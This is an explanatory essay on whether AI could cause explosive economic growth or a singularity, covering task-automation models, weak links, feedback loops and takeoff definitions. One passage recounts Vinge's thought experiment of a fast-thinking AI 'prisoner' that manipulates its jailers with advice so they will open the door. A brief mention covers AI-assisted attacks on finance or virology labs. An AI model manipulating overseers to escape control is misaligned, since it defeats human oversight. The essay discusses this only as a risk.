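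Suppose 100 workers make radios or cut hair. Each can make one radio or give one haircut a day, and people want one haircut for every radio, so 50 workers do each job. Then a new machine lets each radio maker produce ten a day. About nine workers now make radios and the other 91 cut hair, which gives about 91 of each, 82% more than before. A radio now costs a tenth as much as a haircut, so haircuts take up 91% of all spending. Even if radios needed no workers, output would only double from its original level.

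Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth, however good machines become at everything else. They pointed out that economic growth didn't speed up between the Second World War and 2016, even though computers became about 100 billion times as fast. Power stations became only modestly more efficient over that period, because the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for improvement.

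Their model treats output as a combination of many tasks, each performed by either people or machines. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At 0, the economy must combine tasks in fixed proportions, as with the radios and haircuts. Between 0 and 1, more of one task can partly make up for less of another, but the economy can't do without either.

### Machines that do 90% of the tasks

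In a hypothetical economy, people do 100 equally important tasks. Then machines take over 90 of them and can do unlimited amounts of each. The workers all move to the remaining ten tasks, so each of those gets ten times as many people. If the tasks must come in fixed proportions, output rises tenfold and no further.

If the elasticity is 0.5, it rises a hundredfold. Output then behaves like the average speed of a journey. Someone who covers nine-tenths of the route instantly, and the last tenth at the usual speed, arrives in a tenth of the time. If the last tenth also goes ten times as fast, the trip takes a hundredth of the time. In general,

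output is multiplied by (1 / human share of tasks)^(1 / (1 − elasticity))

| Share of tasks machines take over | Elasticity | Output multiplied by | Yearly growth if this takes 15 years | Yearly growth if this takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 100 | 35.9% | 16.6% |
| 99% | 0 | 100 | 35.9% | 16.6% |
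| 99% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 84.8% | 35.9% |

With 90% of tasks automated, growth reaches an explosive 30% a year only if the elasticity is 0.5 and the whole change happens within about 15 years. Even the slowest of the four 90% cases gives growth of 8% a year for three decades, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. But in all four cases growth ends once the workers have moved, because more machines then add nothing and output rises only if people get better at the last ten tasks.

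Some of the example's assumptions favor high growth. It assumes that machines are unlimited and that a payroll clerk can move straight into whatever work is left. It also starts from an economy without machines, though machines already do much of today's work. If their share of all tasks rose from half to 90%, output would rise fivefold or twenty-fivefold, equivalent to growth of 11% or 24% a year over 15 years.

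Growth continues only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking. Each time that share halves, output doubles if the elasticity is 0 and quadruples if it is 0.5. Growth of 30% a year would require the share to halve every 2.6 years in the first case and every 5.3 years in the second. Going from 10% to 5% raises output by the same factor as going from 100% to 50%, even though it involves a tenth as many tasks.

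Slower growth requires much less automation. In a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and economic growth settles at 2% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, that fraction would be only about 1%. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, but they still earn about two-thirds of all income because the tasks they do are in short supply.

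The argument that doing most tasks may not be enough depends on the elasticity of substitution being below 1, so it is only as strong as the evidence for that. If the elasticity were exactly 1, output could reach infinity at a finite date with machines doing only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that new ideas raised output strongly enough.

One argument for a low elasticity is that growth hasn't already exploded. If equipment could easily replace researchers, accumulating more of it would have been enough to cause an explosion, without any further automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also cites a direct estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. That estimate comes from a period when most equipment couldn't do most workers' jobs, so it may be a poor guide to equipment that can. But the relevant question here is whether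 more radios can replace haircuts, and the answer doesn't depend on how good the radio factory is.

A superintelligence would face the same limit. If it made productivity infinite in some tasks but could hardly improve other essential ones, those other tasks would limit output. It might find a way round some of these limits, but not those set by physics, such as the limit that the second law of thermodynamics places on a power station's efficiency.

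### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the three economists behind that model, compares production to a chain in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) and calls the tasks that hold it back "weak links". He thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise American economic growth, which has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. But he expects weak links to delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of those tasks.

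Jones's main example is that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti gave a more extreme example in a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). If the United States had infinite software, it would be only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of GDP. The gain grows quickly with the share of the economy affected. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinite output from 2% of the economy adds 2% to GDP, but infinite output from half of it doubles GDP, and from 90% of it multiplies GDP by ten, even before anyone changes jobs. The example is also limited to the software people already use. The hope is that AI will do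 tasks that software has never done, which in the model means automating more links in the chain rather than strengthening one that is already strong.

Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence suggests that most productivity gains come from machines taking over more tasks and then improving at them. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American businesses between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved as they did but had been kept to the tasks they did in 1950. Switching a task to a machine brings little gain at first, because firms switch when a machine and a person cost about the same. The gain grows afterwards because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do.

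The estimate requires a list of which tasks machines took over and when, and no statistical office keeps one. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research for the list, a step they call "heroic". The 87% is therefore rough, but the general point doesn't depend on the exact figure.

They then used the model to project future growth. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

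Critics of these results mostly accept the weak-links argument but dispute its timing. Growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, because automation may come sooner than Jones considers. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies weak links as a large part of why economists and AI researchers disagree so much.

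The critics seem right that the model can't settle the timing. Both scenarios are based on the speed of past automation, when engineers had to design a separate machine or program for nearly every task. An AI system that can learn most jobs might take over many tasks at once, and we can't tell from seventy years of data on earlier machines and software how fast that would happen. But the critics have no data on it either, and the last few tasks could easily be last because they are unusually hard.

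### When the remaining work is not essential

A task that only people do limits growth only if growth can't continue without it. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. Comedy is probably supplementary, because an economy could double its power stations, factories and laboratories every few years without needing more comedians.

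Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers could do all economically valuable work with enough compute. As compute grows, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, but it may leave some supplementary work to people forever because the compute is more valuable elsewhere. In Fortune's (2026) summary of Restrepo's argument, most jobs matter too little to be worth automating.

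Output then becomes a simple sum:

output = a × compute + b × labour

where a and b are constants. Suppose the two parts start out equal. After ten doublings of compute, with the same number of workers, output is about 500 times as large and labour's share of it has fallen from 50% to 0.1%. No shortage of workers slows this down.

Wages settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same work. If an employer could rent that compute for $20 an hour, a worker couldn't charge $30 for long. Pay may end up higher or lower than it is now, but it stops rising with output. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

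This is nearly the reverse of the 90% example, in which machines are unlimited but almost all the income goes to workers and next to none to machines. The results differ because the two cases rest on different assumptions about the last tasks. If people's remaining work is a bottleneck, their pay should rise sharply as machines multiply, so flat pay alongside fast-growing output means that their work is no longer the bottleneck.

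The share of tasks done by machines is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to whether growth can continue without end. Machines might do 70% of all tasks, including every essential one, or do 99% and still leave essential work in the last 1% that limits growth. Growth without end requires people's share of the essential work to fall to zero, even if they still do other work. Restrepo's results describe the long run, however, and do not show when the bottlenecks would be gone.

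### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They hold this view even though they are "extremely bullish" on what AI will be able to do and accept that growth theory allows an economy to double every year.

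They recommend thinking about how rich people will become before thinking about growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting growth of 4.7% a year, which already sounds high. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. In the earlier table, if the elasticity is 0, people become twice as rich when machines take over half of all tasks. If it is 0.5, doubling requires machines to take over about 30% of tasks, and a tenfold rise requires about 70%.

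According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at the same time:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

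Growth may rise sharply even if automation doesn't reach the whole economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an "extreme" scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth rises to 15% a year. This is the same Charles Jones, so weak links and double-digit growth are evidently compatible. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

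These figures are less surprising than they look, because the high growth rate comes from the speed of automation. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks doubles output, and if that happened in four years, growth would average nearly 20% a year. Moll and Imas could accept both models and still doubt that hospitals, builders and government offices will reorganise around AI within a few years. That doubt is consistent with the models, because the modellers largely assume the pace of automation.

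### Would people's taste for human services slow growth?

The assumption about spending is Baumol's cost disease again. Moll and Imas list three things that could take up more of people's spending as machine-made goods get cheaper: messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", where the human provider is part of what the customer pays for.

Scarce inputs look like the weakest of these reasons over 15 years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people who raise physical limits rarely work out how much growth those limits would still allow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, more expensive metals and energy slow growth, but it remains very fast.

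With relational goods, people prefer a human provider, and better technology can't remove that preference. A café customer may want a human barista even if a machine makes better coffee. Suppose machine-made output grows by 40% a year and the supply of human services doesn't grow at all. GDP then grows by 28% a year if human services make up 30% of it, but by only 4% if their share rises to 90%.

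So the preference could hold growth below 10% only if human services came to more than three-quarters of GDP. Households would have to spend nearly all their extra income on one another's time, no matter how many new products appeared. Erdil and Besiroglu also think people who expect consumers to reject AI's work often fail to take seriously how good the AI might be.

Investment makes the threshold harder to reach because GDP includes new factories and robots as well as coffee. If half of output went into more machines, human services could be at most half of GDP, even if households bought nothing else. In the example, GDP would then still grow by at least 20% a year.

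A discussion with Imas and Phil Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 raised a related reason to expect the human part to shrink. People who sell services to one another also spend some of their income on machine-made goods, so money flows from the human economy to the machine economy. Much of that money then stays there, because machine businesses buy from each other, as when a factory buys robots, and don't need services such as a human barista's. This argument holds as long as the machine economy keeps buying from itself.

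Demand for human services seems more likely to hold down consumption as measured in GDP than to stop machines from multiplying. Such demand would slow the economic loop only if it drew money away from investment, or if investors stopped investing because they couldn't see who would eventually buy the output.

### Buyers, hackers and inventors

People have long worried that automation could leave too few buyers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy based on mass-market production must decline once automation goes far enough, because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) extends this worry to investors. Large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output, and a shrinking consumer market could leave AI innovation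 without enough returns to pay for it.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that nearly all studies of AI and growth examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for.

The best answer to Ford is that the income workers lose goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in tax, which a government can give to people without jobs. If the owners try to save more than firms want to invest, goods go unsold and firms cut production. That could cause a slump, but it is less clear that it would prevent fast growth for 15 years, since governments would have strong reason to get money to people who would spend it.

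Investment can't go on forever without demand for what it produces, though. A firm builds a robot factory because it expects people to eventually want what the robots make. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Demand evidently kept up in those countries, but they could copy products that people elsewhere already wanted and sell many of them abroad. A world economy growing that fast would have no other economy to copy or sell to, so all the demand would have to come from within it.

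Jones warns that a chain with weak links is easy to break, so AI could bring the dangers sooner than the benefits. For example, someone could use a system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Such attacks would have to be large and frequent to keep growth below 10% a year. An economy that would otherwise grow by 15% a year would have to lose more than 4% of its output every year to fall below that rate. If a single attack cut output by a tenth, output would return to its earlier level in about nine months. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. This reply is weaker for an attack that cripples something everyone depends on, such as payments or electricity, and weaker still for a pandemic. Fear of attacks might also do more damage than the attacks if it led banks and utilities to keep AI away from their important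 systems, which would slow automation.

The assumption about research is the easiest to challenge, because double-digit growth may not need faster research. The automated economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches that rate with existing production methods. Moll and Imas themselves describe an enhanced textbook model that produces a short growth explosion, which they explain by machines replacing labour, as in the economic loop. But if machines can't yet replace most physical labour, faster research may be the only way to get high growth soon, and then the assumption matters a great deal.

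Growth would also depend on research to keep accelerating after the burst. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that more output once led to more people and more ideas, which led to more output, and that AI could restore this feedback. The feedback would weaken, as in the research loop, if ideas became harder to find too quickly.

### How much the assumptions add up to

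Requiring several things at once can make an outcome look very unlikely. If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%.

However, they aren't independent. AI that can take over most jobs within a few years can probably do much of the research too, and may help with security. If explosive research isn't necessary, the list is shorter and depends mainly on how quickly automation happens, because the questions about spending and buyers become pressing only after fast automation. Moll and Imas have the stronger case for the next few years, when offices, factories and laws will still be much as they are now. Their case gets weaker towards the end of the 15 years, because machines might by then have had a decade to take over tasks.

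Moll and Andrew Ho have bet money on this against Will MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The bet uses the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

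MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it expects to gain if the chance of such a year is above 20%. It needn't think that explosive growth is likely. The deadline also comes well before the end of the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas discuss. MacAskill's side would win with a single year of 15% growth, even if growth then fell back to 2%, but would lose if growth were 12% for five years, even though that would make Americans 76% richer.

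## Whether a singularity needs superintelligence

Neither feedback loop needs a superintelligence to start. The research loop can begin with AI systems about as good as today's human researchers, and Binder's automated economy runs on robots that can dig, weld and assemble. Growth from either loop might later produce a superintelligence.

That answer covers only growth, but people also use "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction or the end of human control. It also leaves open how much of the world's work machines would have to take over.

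### Three thresholds

Machines might surpass people at AI research, at most paid tasks, or at everything. In each case, cost matters as well as skill. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, call research automatable once AI alone can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

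| Machines surpass people at | Growth to infinity | A jump in growth | A horizon for prediction | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Perhaps for AI software, if r stays above 1 | Yes for AI, but for the economy only if the new abilities are broad | Perhaps for what AI can do | Possible |
| Most paid tasks | Not if the remaining tasks are essential | Yes, if automation is fast or covers the essential tasks | Not necessarily | Possible, if people come to depend on the machines |
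| Everything | In some growth models | In many growth models | Likely | Hard to prevent, but not automatic |

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually think that AI only needs to surpass people at AI research, because it could then learn everything else. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast interview, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible. They were still convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two, and thought that machines able to do ordinary work would be enough to cause this growth.

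The largest growth figures come from assuming that machines can do everything. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, many growth models then give growth of 20% a year or more, and some give infinite output in finite time. This assumption doesn't require superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, since a machine could be slightly better than people at everything without greatly outperforming them.

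Humans might lose control of machines that aren't superintelligent. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the jailers, so the prisoner has years to work out "helpful advice" that will lead them to open the door. The prisoner need not be cleverer than a person. But speed alone doesn't give a machine a reason to escape, and jailers who know about the problem can refuse to take advice.

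### Why Vinge would not count fast growth

Vinge would have rejected most of the table. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so riches without it didn't qualify. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge expected superhuman minds to outpace people by a similar margin.

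Speeding up a human mind might not give it insight beyond a human's. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living", run at high speed, would add up to any human insight, and evidently thought it would not. He used "strong superhumanity" only for a mind of a better kind, and observed that most speculation about superintelligence was about fast minds.

An economy that fits a century of ordinary progress into ten years would therefore be more like the fast dog. It would make the same discoveries people would have made anyway, only sooner. This is a reasonable way to use the word "singularity", and evidence of rapid growth couldn't refute it. But a government would still have to cope with a century of change in a decade, whether or not that change was called a singularity.

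Vinge also thought that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together as a superhuman intelligence, and that teams of people and computers were probably a much easier route to one than AI alone. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Superhuman intelligence might therefore belong to a group, so it is less obvious that an economy full of capable machines would lack it.

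### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for a reading group:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today, across many general fields.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

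Adding people speeds up a job only if they can work on different parts at the same time, while a faster mind can also speed up work that must be done in sequence. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each step takes a person a day, and nobody can start a step before finishing the one before. A mind 100 times as fast as a person finishes the proof in a day. A hundred people need 100 days, because only one of them can work at a time. If the job is to check 100 unrelated proofs, each of which takes a person a day, the fast mind and the hundred people both finish in a day. Groups also lose time to communication, so a fast mind should usually do at least as well as a group with the same total amount of thinking. A group may still do better if its members know different things or approach problems differently, although a single fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

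An AI company could have both speed and numbers. One leading developer's chips could already do the work of about 20 million researchers if the models were good enough, according to the estimate in an earlier section. These AI workers would probably meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence if they could do most intellectual work much faster than people, but the ability to do only AI research would be too narrow.

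It is less clear that millions of copies of one model would produce what a smarter mind could. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one reader pointed out that the world may have a thousand or ten thousand times as many trained composers as it did in the eighteenth century, but it doesn't have a thousand Mozarts. He thought the limit was organisation, because people in a field can only follow so much new work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, whereas a publishable experiment now needs an elaborate stack of flawless layers. Either explanation would limit what a company could gain by running more copies. The copies may also share the same blind spots, which would remove one advantage of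 a group.

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others. Fast minds could design better ones, and so could large groups. In the guide's terms, the forms differ in "direct reach", the problems each can solve itself, but have the same "indirect reach". This is plausible in the long run, but it assumes that research into better minds doesn't stall.

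The economic loop doesn't depend on whether many machines working together can match a more intelligent one. Ten million construction robots can build power stations without forming a collective mind, because most of their work divides into separate jobs. Research is harder to divide, so the question matters much more for the research loop.

### An explosion without a single mind

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the idea of one machine improving itself until it far surpasses everyone "almost certainly wrong". It argues that intelligence has always come from groups. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries did not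 understand what the accounts did for the economy as a whole, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

They expect AI to continue this sequence. People would direct groups of AI agents, agents would copy themselves and divide up difficult problems, and intelligence would grow "like a city". They also see a small version of this inside individual models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering, produce something like a debate among several points of view. Nobody trained them to do this, but training that rewarded only correct answers led to more of it. In experiments that deliberately strengthened the debate, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and three other researchers found that it explained the models' advantage on hard problems.

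The experiments are good evidence that debate helps models reason, but weaker evidence against a single superintelligence, because each debate takes place inside one model. A developer could use the same result to try to build a more powerful model.

The historical argument is stronger, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. In the modern version of the research loop, progress already comes from millions of AI researchers working together, and the growth law doesn't require them to merge into one mind. Any slowdown would come from the role people play. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain in these mixed institutions, with eight billion of them eventually interacting with trillions of agents, or hundreds of agents per person. If people have to approve or understand the important steps, their time becomes a bottleneck. Otherwise, these institutions can grow at machine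 speed.

The plural picture affects the question of control more clearly. Evans and colleagues want institutions for AI agents that resemble courts and markets, with AI systems that audit one another. Designing such institutions is a different task from preventing a single mind from taking over, and success at one wouldn't guarantee success at the other. When they write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", they mean that groups of such agents have begun to form, which is compatible with any growth rate.

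### How little automation might be enough

If many ordinary AI workers can substitute for a superintelligence, they could bring about a singularity after taking over surprisingly little of the economy's work. AI workers can improve algorithms, design chips, produce goods, and do research that raises productivity elsewhere, all of which eventually lead to more or better AI workers. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research combines these effects in one model, and *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that model for a general audience.

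In one model of economic growth, growth becomes explosive and eventually heads toward infinity when a dollar spent on running AI models ultimately produces more than a dollar of output. That return depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Given existing estimates of the first two, automating about 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth in this model.

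A simplified calculation shows how the figure can be so low. Suppose workers earn two-thirds of all income, AI takes over 13.4% of their tasks in every sector, and the supply of AI labour then rises by 1%. That supply depends on the number and quality of chips and how efficiently the software uses them. For the return to research, r, take the earlier estimates of about 5 for chips, 1 for AI software and 0.32 for the technology of the economy as a whole.

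| What the extra AI labour does | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|
| Chip research | 0.67% |
| AI software research | 0.13% |
| Ordinary production, which pays for more chips and other equipment | 0.13% |
| Other research, which raises output and so pays for more of both | 0.06% |
| Total | about 1% |

The original 1% brings another 1%, which brings another, and the process never dies out. With less automation, each increase is smaller than the one before, and the process eventually fades. When 8% of tasks are automated, the original 1% brings about 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5% including the original 1%. At 12%, the total is about 10%. This is why the last few percentage points of automation matter so much. In the full model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13% makes growth explosive.

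Two-thirds of the total comes from chip research. In this sketch, automating a given share of chip research does five times as much as automating the same share of ordinary production. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten. If r for chips were 2 instead of 5, the threshold in the sketch would rise from 13% to 22%. If people kept doing all the chip research, the threshold would be 40%. The value of 5 may be too high, because Forethought points out that the historical figure of about 5 is based on all the inputs to hardware research, including equipment, so AI that supplies only the thinking should yield a lower return.

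The more important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, which means that enough of the work AI can do will make up for any shortage of the work it can't. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead, the formula from the previous section implies that machines doing unlimited amounts of 13% of all tasks would raise output by 32%, and then growth from that source would stop.

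Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, and that with them growth can stay explosive only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The required speed depends on the elasticity, so the 13% is better understood as a lower limit than as a forecast. They call their result "a statement about possibility".

Economists can partly check the assumption as AI spreads. If the elasticity is 1, workers' share of income falls in proportion to their share of tasks, from 67% to about 58% in the sketch. If AI took over that much work and workers' share of income barely changed, the most likely explanation would be that the remaining human tasks had become bottlenecks.

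Just above the threshold, output might still take many decades to approach infinity. In one rough calculation, however, AI does all the software research and a small part of everything else, and output becomes infinite within six years. A small part could be enough because, if r for software is 1, fully automated software research brings back the whole 1% by itself, and any help from the rest of the economy then pushes the total past the threshold. The six-year calculation also leaves out bottlenecks.

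The model doesn't require AI workers to be smarter than the people they replace. Someone who rejects the 13% should therefore dispute the assumption about tasks, because expecting less of machine intelligence wouldn't change the condition.

### Fast progress in a narrow range of work

The 13% result assumes that AI takes over the same share of work in every sector, but it may take over much more of some kinds of work than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones affect whether the research loop accelerates. By their rough calculation, an extra point on a capabilities index has to raise research effort by about 15% for that to happen, whether or not it also helps with other work, such as running a hospital.

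Suppose AI software improves by 10% in one year, 20% in the next and 40% in the year after that. In the first year, each 1% improvement makes AI 0.5% more useful to the wider economy. If that 0.5% halves every year, AI's usefulness rises by 5% each year. Researchers at the company developing the software would see progress double in speed every year, while its customers would see steady growth.

This could happen if AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. A computer can't easily check how well someone has settled a dispute between two departments, and useful data on such work may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

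AI research includes both easily checked and hard-to-check work, and the easily checked parts may have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed. The research loop could then speed up for a while and slow down before it produced anything like a superintelligence.

AI with narrow skills can still start a limited economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop from better AI to more income to more chips works for a single company as well as for a whole economy. A developer whose models can only program may sell enough programming to buy many more chips, long before the effect shows up in GDP. AI companies' revenues have been growing about threefold a year, but investors rather than customers still fund most of their spending, so for now the loop depends largely on expectations about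 future AI.

The line between narrow and broad is also less sharp than in the model. Software runs banks, warehouses and power grids, so better programming affects all of them. Skills learned on checkable problems may also carry over to other work. AI research could therefore be accelerating even if economic output has changed little, and rapid change in AI doesn't guarantee that the economy will follow.

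### Research first or ordinary work first

Forethought's Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill expect AI to take over AI software research first, then chip design, and finally chip manufacturing. Software research takes place entirely on computers, and the companies that would automate it already employ the researchers, so they can study the work and collect data on it. Chip researchers mostly work at other companies, learn much of what they know through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Automating chip manufacturing would also require advanced robots for mining, transport and construction.

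The delays support the same conclusion. Better software has to wait for a training run, a better chip has to wait for a factory to make it, and a larger supply of chips has to wait for a new factory to be built.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 50% | A trillionfold |
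| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 75% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | A hundred-thousandfold |

Forethought describes these figures as very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The pattern is more informative than the numbers. The later a loop can start, the more likely it is to keep accelerating. Robots that build robots and chip factories start at the borderline for accelerating growth, as in the industrial explosion, so even slight improvements in technology push them over it.

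In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to automate ordinary work first. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research perhaps as much again, together about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that replacing ordinary labour is worth far more than replacing researchers.

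They also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look. Of 14 tasks in an official description of a medical scientist's job, they judged that six needed only abstract reasoning. Just one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI system that could do the whole job could also do many jobs that are more routine. They therefore expect several visible and disruptive waves of automation before growth or science speeds up dramatically. They call this a "general automation explosion".

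The argument from past growth shows where most of the money is, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if research labour suddenly became a thousand times as plentiful. The argument from job descriptions is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, which doesn't involve manual lab work such as preparing tissue samples. Human AI researchers are also expensive, which makes replacing them attractive even if the first AI workers cost a lot to run. Research can also tolerate more failures than a bank's payment system can, because one good idea can make up for many failed ones.

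Erdil and Barnett have a stronger case for doubting that AI research could get far by itself. Computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about three- or fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress needs more computing power as well as more ideas. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment is about 0.7. They calculate that if researchers and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other, a feedback loop that relied on software alone would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

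So the two sides may both be right about different stages. AI could take over much of AI research first and then run short of chips, after which progress would depend on automating the industries that supply them. In a similar scenario from Forethought, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and a later explosion driven by chips starts slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast. A thousandfold gain equals about two and a half years of progress at the recent pace, with effective computing power doubling every three months.

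Forethought describes two other scenarios. In the gradual one, software and chip design aren't enough to keep progress accelerating, so the explosion has to wait for robots and factories. It begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster. Only the rapid scenario resembles Good's original story. In the other two, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large expansion of industry, so much of the economic change would come before superintelligence.

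## What past accelerations show about sudden change

Forethought's rapid scenario takes months, and its gradual one takes the years needed to build robots and factories. History might help us judge which is more likely, but only if "sudden" is defined so that evidence could show a change was not sudden.

### Two definitions of sudden

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified transitions by how long they take. According to the definitions quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a fast transition takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Almost every scenario described so far is moderate on this scale, from a software explosion lasting months to an industrial explosion lasting years, so the scale doesn't distinguish between the views most people now hold.

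In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, suggested a test based on world output instead. He defined a takeoff as slow if the economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff would be unlike anything in the economic record.

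A singularity in the strict mathematical sense can be slow by this test. In the earlier example of an economy that becomes infinite in year 40, output doubles between years 32 and 36, before the first one-year doubling begins in year 38. Such growth counts as fast only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before.

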